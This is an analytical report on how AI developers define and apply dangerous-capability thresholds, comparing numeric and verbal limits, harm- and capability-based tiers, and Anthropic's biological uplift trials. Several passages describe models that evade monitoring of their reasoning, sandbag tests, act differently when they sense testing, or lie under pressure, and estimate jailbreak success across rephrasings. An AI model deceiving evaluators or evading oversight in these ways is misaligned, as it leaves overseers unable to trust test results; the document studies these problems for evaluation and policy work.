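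Suppose, for example, that small criminal gangs attempt 1,000 break-ins a year at mid-sized companies. They succeed in 100 and do $2 million of damage each time, or $200 million in total. A new model then automates the whole attack. The gangs use it to attempt twice as many break-ins, with the same success rate, and the yearly damage rises by another $200 million. The model clearly automates "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets", one of the abilities in OpenAI's Tier 2. But if a company with a harm-based threshold has decided that "severe" begins at $1 billion, the model is well below it.

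If each break-in did $20 million of damage instead, because the typical victim was a hospital network, the additional harm would be $2 billion and the model would exceed both thresholds, even though its abilities and test scores would be the same.

A model can also cross a harm-based threshold long after its release because more gangs adopt it, and it can do so without coming near a capability-based threshold. For example, a chatbot that only writes convincing scam emails doesn't automate an attack from start to finish, but it could cause enormous total damage if a million fraudsters used it.

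The second type has the better target because harm is what people care about. OpenAI's tiers are also meant to address harm, and OpenAI describes them as listing things a model might do, or help someone do, that "could meaningfully increase risk of severe harm". In effect, OpenAI judged harm once, when it wrote the tiers, while Google DeepMind has to judge it again for every model.

Capability-based thresholds are much easier for outsiders to use than harm-based ones. A researcher with the right version of the model could try to demonstrate an automated attack on a well-defended test network, and success would be strong evidence that the model had crossed the threshold, whatever the developer thought. To prove that a model had crossed a harm-based threshold, the researcher would also need to know how many attackers there are, how many of them would use the model and how much damage they would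 do. The developer doesn't know these things either, but it is entitled to make its own estimate, and a critic's different estimate wouldn't prove it wrong.

### Does Anthropic have a cyber threshold?

Anterola and colleagues reported in July 2026 that "Anthropic has no cyber threshold". This is correct for the document they used, the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 2.2 mentioned destructive cyberattacks but left the threshold undecided, and version 3.0 dropped the category.

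The compliance framework, however, has cyber tiers. When Anthropic published the framework in December 2025, it announced that the framework covered cyber offence and set out tiers for evaluating models against each risk category. The September system card describes two cyber tiers. In Tier 1, a model provides meaningful technical help with known attack methods but still needs people to complete large operations. In Tier 2, it conducts operations completely and autonomously, develops novel offensive capabilities and persists by adapting to obstacles. These tiers inform which protections Anthropic must develop before a broad release, so they are capability thresholds in the ordinary sense. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 and added that it was "getting closer to Tier 2".

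This correction matters because SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow the compliance framework. The paper's table of cyber thresholds leaves out the only one from Anthropic that California could enforce. Others could easily make the same mistake. METR's comparison of twelve companies' policies also lists the voluntary documents for both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Anthropic's two tiers do not cover a model that can run a large attack from start to finish without human help, but only with known methods. Tier 1 covers models that still need people, and Tier 2 requires novel capabilities. OpenAI's Tier 2 does cover this model, because its description includes automating whole attacks and does not require novelty.

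The difference may already matter for real models. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 searched fully patched open-source software for flaws, with no hints about where to look, and took control of the program's flow of execution on 17 targets. In another, it turned known Firefox crashes into working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts, although some of the browser's usual defences were absent. OpenAI's Tier 2 includes automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". Someone applying that wording to Anthropic's results could reasonably argue that Mythos 5.1 belongs in the middle of OpenAI's three tiers, while Anthropic places it in the lower of its own two. Anthropic could answer that hijacking a program in a test setup falls far short of compromising a defended organization. Its stated reason for choosing Tier 1 is that it has "yet to see novel offensive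 capability", which would matter much less under OpenAI's wording.

### Models that act alone, and models that persuade

Uplift and baselines make sense when a model helps a person, but they fit loss of control badly because the model itself is the danger. OpenAI instead compares the model with human experts. In Tier 2, a model is broadly equivalent to an expert at complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection by a variety of tests, including monitoring of its written reasoning. In Tier 3, it surpasses the most expert humans on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that it is escaping human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the part on AI self-improvement, for which its voluntary policy has a numeric threshold.

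Tiers like these pose an unusual testing problem because they are defined by a model's ability to hide from testers. A developer can get around this by instructing a model to slip a hidden flaw past a monitor and counting how often it succeeds, but that works only if the model tries its hardest. One of OpenAI's examples of Tier 1 behaviour is a model that may subtly underperform on a test when someone tells it to. At Tier 3, a successful deception could look the same as a clean test result, so test results become weaker evidence as a model fits the tier's description more closely.

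OpenAI's public framework has no worded tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI considers its approach exploratory and believes that monitoring a model after release may address the risk better than testing it beforehand. OpenAI may well be right about safety, but the lack of tiers fits poorly with the EU Code's requirement for measurable ones. The longer document that OpenAI keeps for the EU might contain some.

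Anthropic has written two thresholds for influence campaigns, and both include percentages. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than 50% of the infrastructure steps of an influence campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. It reaches Tier 2 if it can run deceptive campaigns from start to finish with "less than 10% human oversight" and can also build relationships, exploit trust and change a person's beliefs over the long term without that person noticing.

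The percentages depend on what one counts. Suppose an operator spends an hour a week choosing whom to target, and the model then writes and posts 10,000 messages on its own. Human oversight is close to zero if measured in messages, but might be nearly complete if measured in important decisions. In the system card, Anthropic does not give a unit for oversight or list the steps that make up the 50%. The other half of Tier 2 is even harder to assess, because it depends on whether real people come to trust the model and stay persuaded. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on people simulated by Claude, and it acknowledges that success with them may not carry over to a real audience.

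### The case for words

Evasion is not the only reason qualitative thresholds remain popular. They can describe exactly what a developer fears, a beginner with a working weapon, while a test can only measure something related, such as knowledge of virology.

Tests also quickly stop being useful. Anthropic has dropped CyberGym, a benchmark on reproducing software flaws, from its system cards because its models score too high for the results to be informative. It plans to drop a test on evading the screening of DNA orders because it increasingly doubts that a good score means a biologically viable design. On its test of influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced training to refuse harmful requests got median scores of 29.5 and 28.5, close to the maximum of 32. Because Anthropic defines its tiers in words rather than as scores on these tests, it can replace a test that stops working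 without rewriting the definitions.

The definitions do change, though. Anthropic's CB-2 refers to the expertise that is "currently" the primary barrier to novel weapons, and that barrier could change. Anthropic (2026) lists two revisions to the thresholds in its voluntary policy within two months. In April 2026 it clarified the threshold for automated AI research, which referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers had noticed that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic specified the first. Outsiders were able to improve this threshold because they could read it, even though they could not have tested a model against it. In May Anthropic changed the threshold for novel weapons to match the danger it had in mind more closely.

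The main drawback of verbal thresholds is that applying them takes judgment, which gets harder as models approach the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was below an earlier version of its threshold for AI research. It conceded that confidently ruling out that the model had reached the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already decided not to rely on those assessments alone, and had promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly stronger than Claude Opus 4.5. This is a sensible way to handle a vague threshold, because protection no longer depends entirely on judging whether a model has reached it.

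Even a sympathetic critic can find threshold decisions impossible to check. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card for Anthropic's November models, calls the company's decisions "a function of vibes". Mowshowitz thinks most of them turn out well and agrees that the new model is below CB-2, but he wants to know "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". The only verdict he rejects outright is the one on automated AI research, where he can base his objection on a number. Anthropic's September system card had cited the absence of a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress, and Mowshowitz reports that METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

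## Thresholds stated as numbers

Few developers have published a numeric threshold for a dangerous capability. Of those that have, OpenAI and Anthropic put theirs in voluntary policies, and Google DeepMind and xAI later deleted theirs.

### How rare the numbers are

The most detailed evidence comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for numeric thresholds on risk, and none scored above 10% for numeric thresholds on the safeguards of a released model. A safeguard threshold would be, for example, a limit of 1% on successful jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions.

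On their scale, 0% means that a framework doesn't mention a subject, 10% that it barely acknowledges it, 25% that it partly addresses it, and so on up to 100%. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency. The team concedes that reasonable people could disagree about where "partially addressed" ends and "moderately addressed" begins. They scored whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, so a company could score well with a threshold set so high that a dangerous model wouldn't reach it.

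Some of the scores are debatable. For example, Google DeepMind received 50% for numeric security thresholds because its framework refers to the security levels of RAND, a research organization. RAND's levels are numbered, but each number stands for a description of the attackers a company should be able to keep out, so a stricter scorer might have called them qualitative.

The study also predates most of the compliance frameworks. Anthropic's came out in December 2025, but the team scored the company's voluntary policy, which they considered more comprehensive. OpenAI's compliance framework and the latest texts from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI came out after the study. The scores therefore describe what companies wrote when few legal requirements applied to the content.

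Later reviews suggest that the legal deadlines changed little. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, eight experts graded eight companies and listed measurable thresholds among the basic requirements that companies still failed to meet. The index also advised Anthropic to replace loosely defined criteria with quantitative ones. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, did take Anthropic's compliance framework into account, but classed its thresholds as qualitative and gave Anthropic nearly the same advice. It found that thresholds across the industry were "rarely quantitative", though for xAI it used an August 2025 framework that the company had already replaced.

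The July index found some numeric thresholds at Meta. For two of the three cyber outcomes in Meta's framework, a model first attempts a set of simple challenges. If it scores below a certain level, Meta treats the risk as "moderate or lower". If it scores higher, it attempts a more complex set. But one of the index's reviewers complained that Meta's thresholds were "undisclosed". For chemical and biological weapons, the Future of Life Institute found no performance thresholds.

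Anthropic avoids committing to particular tests. It argues that AI is developing too fast for the company to specify in advance, at least yet, which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It accepts the drawback that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

### xAI's two limits

xAI's December 2025 framework allowed a model to be released only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry on an internal test that xAI built with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. The model's rate of dishonesty also had to be below 50% on MASK, which tests whether models lie under pressure.

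MASK compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers when it has a reason to lie. The prompts describe realistic situations in which a false statement would be useful, without telling the model to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) reports that the filters for these prompts also required an AI to have responded deceptively. The test therefore concentrates on situations likely to produce lies, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that a model lies in half of its ordinary conversations. This makes xAI's limit more reasonable than it first looks, although it still permits a model that lies in 49% of these situations.

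Both limits are safeguard thresholds, so a less capable model can fail them while a more capable one passes. For example, a model that knows almost no virology would fail the 1-in-20 limit if it tried to answer every restricted question, even if most of its answers were wrong. A model that knows as much as a leading virologist would pass if it refused 96% of the questions.

xAI also listed four tests that do measure capability:

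- the Virology Capabilities Test, on practical laboratory skills;
- WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge;
- BioLP-bench, in which a model has to find the mistake in a laboratory protocol;
- Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges.

None of them had a threshold. xAI wrote that it planned to add thresholds, but its next framework, in June 2026, dropped even the two limits xAI already had. That framework refers to risk tiers for each category of risk without setting them out, and says the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

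A threshold on Cybench would have been useful between December and June. In December, xAI reported that its models were below a human professional at offensive hacking, so it relied on its basic policy of refusing harmful requests. By June, it wrote that frontier models, given the right software tools, could already provide "meaningful uplift" in developing exploits and carrying out attacks. That statement covered frontier models in general, so readers can't tell whether or when xAI's own models passed the professional level.

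xAI's limits seem to contradict SaferAI's finding that no company had more than a trace of a numeric safeguard threshold. The team scored the framework that xAI (2025) published on August 20, but this doesn't explain the discrepancy, because that version contained the same two limits. The explanation is how they classified them. Stelling and colleagues counted both limits as indicators of risk, with "no deployment" as the required response, and gave xAI 10% for numeric risk thresholds and 0% for numeric safeguard thresholds.

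This classification is hard to defend for the 1-in-20 limit. One of the team's own examples of a numeric safeguard threshold is a refusal rate above 99%, and xAI's limit amounts to a refusal rate above 95%. The team had better grounds for the low score on risk thresholds, because xAI never explained why either test was a good indicator of danger and set no number for cyberattacks or for nuclear and radiological weapons. xAI should count as an exception when the study is cited as evidence that no developer had a measurable safeguard limit in 2025.

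### How fast AI research is going

Most numeric capability thresholds concern AI that speeds up AI research. Companies have data on their own progress, and a rate of progress is easier to quantify than the help a model gives a terrorist.

OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework includes a numeric threshold for AI self-improvement. As Stelling and colleagues quote it, the highest level includes achieving "a generational model improvement", such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. This pace must hold "sustainably for several months". OpenAI commits to halting further development at this level.

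The fraction is exact, but OpenAI has to decide what to apply it to. Suppose the step from o1 to o3 took 100 days between announcements, but 200 days from the start of the work to the release. One fifth is then either 20 days or 40. OpenAI would also have to decide which later improvements are as large as that step. The quoted wording includes no test for this, and a company that releases many small updates may never release an obvious new generation.

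The pace must also last several months to meet the threshold. At 20 days per generation, three months is enough time for four new generations of models. OpenAI would be certain that it had crossed the threshold only after building all four, although the threshold is meant to stop development before it gets out of control.

The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on April 2, 2026 sets a threshold for automated research that can be met in two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, defined as "within a factor of 5". The second is that the rate of AI progress doubles compared with what Anthropic would expect if AI made no significant contribution to the research. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, is responsible for much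 of the doubling.

Anthropic gives an example of doubling the rate of progress. If developers in a normal year use 3 times as much computing power as the year before, and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient, the "effective scaleup" is 9 times. Two such years would give a scaleup of 81 times (9 × 9), so the rate has doubled if developers achieve that in one year.

This threshold is higher than it sounds, because AI would have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress to double the pace of progress overall. If computing power still grows only threefold in a year, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three years of normal algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one year.

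The same arithmetic helps to assess METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic (about 1.9 times, possibly 3), on which Mowshowitz based his objection to the company's verdict. If the estimate describes the pace of algorithmic progress and the growth of computing power is unchanged, a factor of 1.9 produces a yearly scaleup of about 24 times. Overall progress would be about 1.45 times the normal rate, well short of double. A factor of 3 would produce exactly 81 times and meet the threshold. Neither assumption is certain, and the growth rates are only Anthropic's illustration, but critics and the company can at least see what they disagree about, whereas a threshold worded as "significantly help" doesn't allow a similar calculation.

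Several of Anthropic's terms are still undefined. The policy refers to progress in "AI aggregate capabilities" without naming an index that measures them. The normal rate is the rate of progress in a year when AI contributes little to AI research. Such years are already past, so the rate will become harder to estimate over time. Anthropic's September system card cited the absence of a *sustained* doubling, but under the April wording, the threshold applies as soon as Anthropic observes or expects a doubling, regardless of how long it lasts.

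Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework included a similar number. It referred to models that substantially accelerate AI progress, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. Stelling and colleagues compare this text with version 3.0 and show that Google DeepMind replaced both the factor and the baseline years with substantial acceleration "from historical rates". Google DeepMind also merged two cyber thresholds that had quantitative benchmarks into a single definition without them.

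| Number | What it limits or measures | Where it stands | Left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI: under 1 in 20 | Answers to restricted questions | Removed from the compliance framework in June 2026 | Whether testers use jailbreaks |
| xAI: under 1 in 2 | Dishonesty on MASK | Removed from the compliance framework in June 2026 | Why this level is safe enough |
| OpenAI: one fifth of the 2024 time | Speed of a generational improvement | Voluntary policy | "Generational", "equivalent", "several months" |
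| Anthropic: double the normal rate | Progress in overall AI capabilities | Voluntary policy | The measure of capabilities; the normal rate |
| Google DeepMind: "e.g. 2x" | Acceleration of AI progress | Removed in 2025 | Whether 2x was a limit or only an example |

These numbers differ in legal status. SB 53 took effect two days after xAI published its December framework, so California could hold the company to both limits for about six months. Those limits were safeguard thresholds, however, while the numeric capability thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic are in voluntary policies. Anthropic's compliance framework includes automated research, but the Future of Life Institute found the numeric version of that threshold only in the voluntary policy.

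### Ways a number can fail

A test stops being informative when models get nearly everything right. The Future of Life Institute observed in July 2026 that advanced models had "increasingly saturated capability benchmarks", and Anthropic dropped CyberGym from its system cards for this reason. If a company had set its capability threshold for dangerous hacking at 60% on CyberGym, every new model would now exceed it and get the stronger safeguards, whether it needed them or not. That would be expensive but safe. Saturation is riskier for a safeguard threshold, because once every model passes an easy test of refusals, passing no longer shows that the safeguards work.

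A company whose models keep exceeding a threshold also has a strong incentive to remove it. In February 2025, xAI (2025) published a draft framework that, according to Stelling and colleagues, included specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released that July, exceeded the ones for cyber capabilities. The framework that xAI published in August, within weeks of that release, contained no capability thresholds. xAI had called the February document a first draft for future models that were not yet in development, so the change didn't break a promise. xAI may also have had good reasons for the change that it didn't share.

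Developers also choose the test and how to run it. xAI's 1-in-20 limit depended on an internal set of questions, so nobody outside the company could repeat the test. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, points out that xAI didn't specify whether the limit applied with or without jailbreaks. This matters because a model that refuses nearly every plain request may answer many of the same questions when a user disguises them. The framework also allowed models to answer restricted questions from vetted users, or when the information was easy to find elsewhere, so a tester would have to know whether such answers count toward the limit.

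Developers can also train a model to do well on the test itself. There is no well-documented case of a company doing this to get past a threshold in its framework, and for safeguards it is hard to distinguish from legitimate safety training. Training a model to refuse dangerous questions is supposed to lower the share it answers. This becomes a problem only if the model learns to recognise the test's typical phrasing and still answers the same questions when they are worded differently.

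xAI's framework describes two ways in which a score could improve without a matching improvement in the model. One is that a model may behave differently if it can tell that it is in a test, which xAI acknowledges as a difficulty for the whole industry. The other is the system prompt, a set of instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. xAI uses it to tell its models not to deceive people. If testers leave that instruction in place, a model may score well on MASK and still lie in a product whose developer has written a different prompt.

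Even an honestly obtained score on a sound test may be only weakly related to the harm a model could cause. The 1-in-20 limit is an average over many questions, so a model that answers four out of 100 restricted questions passes. Those four could be on unrelated subjects, or they could all be about how to get around controls on dangerous materials, which xAI lists among the critical steps towards a weapon.

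A model could also satisfy the limit and still be quite easy for a persistent user to misuse. If someone tries 20 phrasings of a question and each independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance of getting at least one answer is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses one version will often refuse the next, but determined people also learn from refusals.

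The connection between MASK and loss of control is even looser. A model that lies under pressure may be harder to supervise, but a model could escape supervision without telling any of the lies that MASK counts. The Future of Life Institute reviewed the August framework and found that xAI had not tied either limit to a specific threat scenario or to specific safeguards. xAI's own revisions support this finding, because neither limit changed when the company changed its definition of a catastrophe. In August it defined one as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and in December it adopted California's definition, which covers the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

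### The case for a flawed number

The usual reply is that people can at least check a bad number, as happened with one of xAI's limits. When xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, it wrote that the MASK results did "not currently pose serious concerns", because it didn't expect people to use the model as a general assistant. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* compared this with the framework, which required a dishonesty rate below one half for deployment and made no exception for programming models. The two public documents were enough to show that xAI was applying a condition it had never written down. The post added that xAI hadn't reported whether the model met the 1-in-20 limit.

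Numbers also make it easier to notice when a company weakens its framework. Stelling and colleagues could show exactly what Google DeepMind had removed because the earlier text contained "2x" and a range of years. Changing "substantial" to "significant" in a verbal threshold might weaken a framework just as much, but that would be much harder to prove.

Checking a number can show that a company broke its own rule, but this doesn't by itself show that a model is dangerous. The same post calls xAI's thresholds "near-meaningless" and argues that meeting them provides little evidence of safety. Even a bad threshold may reveal how seriously a company takes its commitments, because a company that ignores an easy limit is unlikely to respect a demanding one. But if regulators and journalists focus on what they can count, a developer has reason to choose numbers that are easy to meet and unrelated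 to its most dangerous models.

A numeric threshold is most useful to outsiders when the test is public, the settings are fixed and the developer must report the result. Among xAI's tests, MASK came closest to meeting these conditions, but it measured honesty rather than the ability to cause harm. The internal biology and chemistry test measured something closer to that ability, but outsiders could not see the questions or, for Grok Code Fast 1, the result. Under the June 2026 framework, a critic could no longer make the complaint about Grok Code Fast 1, because xAI would only have to answer that it had considered the MASK score in its overall judgment.

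## How test results become a verdict

xAI is not unusual in leaving the final decision to an overall judgment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all run tests with preset levels, but a score mainly tells their staff how closely to examine a model.

### From indicators to a decision

This mixed procedure has five steps, and judgment enters at every one.

Staff first choose the indicators. For biological weapons, Anthropic has used multiple-choice questions, long automated tasks, interviews in which specialists probe the model, and uplift trials with human volunteers. Some of these are only loosely connected to the threshold. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports scores on a set of questions about creative biology but admits it doesn't know what a passing score would be.

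Next, developers set a level for each indicator. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels so that it gets a warning before a model reaches one of those levels. In its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5, Google announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for a cyber level but not the level itself. It responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. Outsiders learned from the alert that Google had to examine the model more closely, but Google alone decided what that examination showed.

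A level can also be too lenient or out of date. To rule out that Opus 4.5 could do the job of a junior AI researcher, Anthropic surveyed 18 of its technical staff and required, among other conditions, that fewer than half believe it could. None did, but eight of these experienced users could have said yes without breaching that condition. That would have been strong evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. On a test of virology knowledge, Anthropic's level was 22.1%, the average score of human experts. Opus 4.5 scored 47.7%, and even Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in early 2025, had beaten the experts.

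The third step is testing. Anthropic takes the cautious approach of recording the highest automated score that any version of a model achieves, including versions without safety training. Trials with people take longer, so for Opus 4.5 Anthropic ran them on an earlier version. It then used automated scores to argue that the earlier version was as capable as the released one.

Experts then weigh the results. OpenAI considers outside evaluations and the findings of specialists who try to get dangerous help from the model. It also considers the quality of the tests, and may discount a score if the test was poor.

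In the last step, someone decides on the verdict. For Opus 4.5, an Anthropic team that tests for dangerous capabilities wrote a report, a second internal team criticised it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) made the decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and under the company's voluntary policy, its leadership has the final say. OpenAI's compliance framework calls the verdict "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" but doesn't name who makes it.

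How a company weighs evidence can change even a simple count. In February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 staff members whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher if it had three months of improvements to its tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic asked the last five to clarify their answers, and its summary then reported that none of the 16 believed the model could replace such a researcher. The follow-up was sensible if the five had misread the question. But if a company rechecks only the answers that suggest a threshold has been crossed, the number of such answers can fall but not rise.

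The procedure also treats low and high scores differently. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, a low score can be strong evidence that a model is below a threshold, but no score is enough on its own to establish that the model has crossed one. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 distinguishes *rule-out* tests, where a low score shows that a model is below a threshold, from *rule-in* tests, which are harder and are meant to show that a model has crossed one. A high score on a rule-out test means only that the test can't show the model is below the threshold. By November 2025, Anthropic had added that passing a rule-in test doesn't automatically settle the matter either, because the two executives decide on all the evidence. OpenAI also accepts that some tests can help show that a model hasn't crossed a threshold, but that passing them doesn't establish that it has.

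### Claude Opus 4: close enough to the lower threshold

Anthropic's verdicts on biological risk are the best public record of this procedure because the company has published results from uplift trials. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one for Anthropic and none for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI.

Anthropic judges its models against two biological thresholds. The lower one, now called CB-1, concerns help for people with basic technical backgrounds. In 2025, the higher one concerned help for state weapons programmes. It has since become CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. A model that crossed the lower threshold needed the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which include filters that block dangerous answers and stronger protection against theft of the model.

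Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a trial for the lower threshold in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days for a written planning task. The control group had basic internet resources, and another group also had Opus 4 without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the results. Anthropic's threat analysis treated an uplift of 2.8 times or less as acceptable and an uplift of 5 times or more as a significant additional risk.

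The control group averaged 25% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. Every participant also made at least one critical error. The uplift alone was within the acceptable range, which ended at 2.8, but Anthropic found it too close to that limit to rule out that the model had crossed the capability threshold.

This was reasonable because the groups were so small. Anthropic reported a margin of 13 percentage points around both averages. If the control group's true average had been 20% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been 3.15 times, above the acceptable level. Anthropic also points out that written plans are a weak proxy for practical work.

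On two automated virology tests, Anthropic treated scores below 50% as ruling out that a model had crossed the lower threshold and scores above 80% as ruling it in. With five attempts at each, Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. Although one score exceeded the rule-in level, Anthropic concluded only that it "could not conclusively rule out" a crossing. Readers could not fully check this verdict, because Anthropic kept some of the levels and results secret for security reasons and shared the complete assessment only with its outside testers.

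### Claude Opus 4.5: 1.97 against a level of 2

For the higher threshold, Anthropic ran a different trial, in which experts with PhD-level training wrote a protocol for a specialised virology task. Anthropic registered two warning levels in advance: an uplift of more than 2 times, and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, out of a possible 18, among the people who used the model. A low failure count is a warning sign because it means the model is more capable.

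Participants with Opus 4.5 averaged 66.8% and made 5.8 critical failures. Their uplift over the control group was 1.97 times, just under the level. The same card gives an uplift of 1.82 times for Opus 4, but this came from a separate trial with its own control group, in which participants had two days instead of four. The 2.53 in Opus 4's own system card came from a different trial, for the lower threshold.

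| Trial | Participants | Level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, lower threshold | Groups of 8 to 10, up to two days | Up to 2.8× acceptable; 5× or more a significant added risk | 2.53× |
| Opus 4, expert virology | PhD-level experts, two days | Not given separately | 1.82×; 8.4 critical failures |
| Opus 4.5, expert virology | PhD-level experts, four days | More than 2×, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures | 1.97×; 5.8 critical failures |
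| Opus 4.6, expert virology | PhD-level experts, three days | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures | 6.6 critical failures |
| Opus 4.6, creative biology | 20 molecular biologists with PhDs, up to 20 hours | A significant difference, with some participants fully succeeding | About 2×; no plan broadly judged likely to succeed |

The increase in uplift from 1.82 to 1.97 looks small, partly because Anthropic measures uplift as a ratio. Dividing the average score of each group that used the model by its uplift gives control scores of about 27% in the Opus 4 trial and 34% in the Opus 4.5 trial. In percentage points, the uplift rose by half, from about 22 to 33. Some of that increase may be because people had two extra days to use the model.

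The gap between 1.97 and 2 is too small to mean much. The group with Opus 4.5 would have reached a ratio of 2 if its average score had been one percentage point higher. Anthropic didn't say in its description of the trial how many people took part. If each group had ten people whose scores typically differed from their group's average by 13 points, chance would shift the ratio by about 0.27 in either direction, nine times the gap.

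Even passing the level would not have put Opus 4.5 over the threshold. Anthropic had described the level as "an important signal of increasing model capabilities" and as very conservative, since a single critical failure would probably make a protocol useless. It concluded that the model was below the higher threshold, but that this was "less clear" than it would have liked. Much of its doubt was about the threshold itself. Anthropic had limited knowledge of state weapons programmes, partly because the information is restricted, and wasn't sure which abilities would help them most.

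Anthropic expressed very different degrees of confidence within this card. In the summary of its decision, it warned that clearly ruling out the threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible". In the chapter on the tests, it judged current models to be "significantly far away" from the same threshold, a phrase it had also used for Opus 4 six months earlier.

### Claude Opus 4.6: a new level

Three months later, Anthropic repeated the expert virology trial with Claude Opus 4.6 and lowered the warning level, so that the warning would come only if participants averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures instead of 4.5. Anthropic said that, after further analysis and expert advice, it considered the new level closer to the obstacles people meet when turning a written protocol into physical work. The Opus 4.6 card doesn't mention the other warning level, an uplift of more than 2 times, which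 Opus 4.5 had nearly reached.

Participants with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, so the model would have stayed clear of the old level too, and the change didn't affect this verdict. It could affect a later one, because a model whose users averaged three failures would have triggered the old warning but wouldn't trigger the new one. The new level may well be better, since a protocol with three fatal mistakes is still useless. But a company that revises a level just after a model has come near it invites suspicion, and outsiders can't tell whether it made the change for scientific reasons or for convenience.

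The results are also hard to compare. Anthropic's November card gave an average score of 66.8% with 5.8 critical failures for people using Opus 4.5, but its February card gives 61% and 5.6. Anthropic may have regraded the protocols, but it doesn't explain the difference in its description of the trial. On either set of figures, people did worse with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5. Those using Opus 4.6 had three days instead of four, which may fully explain their worse results.

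Anthropic also ran a new trial with 20 molecular biologists, split between a group with the model and a control group. Those with the model scored about twice as high. Anthropic had registered two conditions: a significant difference between the groups and at least some participants who fully succeeded. The trial did not meet the second condition because the graders didn't broadly judge any plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed. A twofold uplift had been a warning level in the virology trial, but it was not enough by itself here.

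By this point, Anthropic had to rely almost entirely on human trials and expert opinion. Opus 4.6 passed the rule-out level on all six of Anthropic's short computational biology tests, whereas Opus 4.5 had passed it on three. Anthropic wrote that its automated tests for the higher threshold no longer gave a meaningful signal. It judged the model to be below the threshold based on the trials, probing by more than a dozen experts, and quantitative risk modelling, but added that "the margin for future rule-outs is narrowing". In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with the level of safeguards Anthropic chose but argued that its process was breaking down and might not get the right answer for Opus 5.

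### Claude Opus 4.7 and later: verdicts by comparison

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic based its verdict on Claude Opus 4.7 largely on comparisons with other models. According to *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz's review of the system card, the company found the model did not differ substantially from Opus 4.6 on any of the main risks. In biology it was weaker than Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already assessed. Mowshowitz summed up the reasoning as "they were comfortable with Mythos and this is weaker".

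Relying on an earlier verdict about a stronger model saves a great deal of work. If the stronger model is below the threshold, a weaker one is too, provided the comparison covers the right abilities. But any mistake in assessing Mythos Preview would carry over to Opus 4.7, and a new trial that might expose the mistake becomes less likely. A series of small capability gains could also take models past the threshold unnoticed, as with a baseline that moves with every release.

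The verdicts on stronger models did not become clearer. In *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic placed the model below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September, it placed Claude Mythos 5.1 below the same threshold "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, points to Anthropic's dependence on labour-intensive evaluations. Few outsiders could repeat these evaluations, because they would have to recruit specialists and pay them for days of work.

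### What changed in Anthropic's policy

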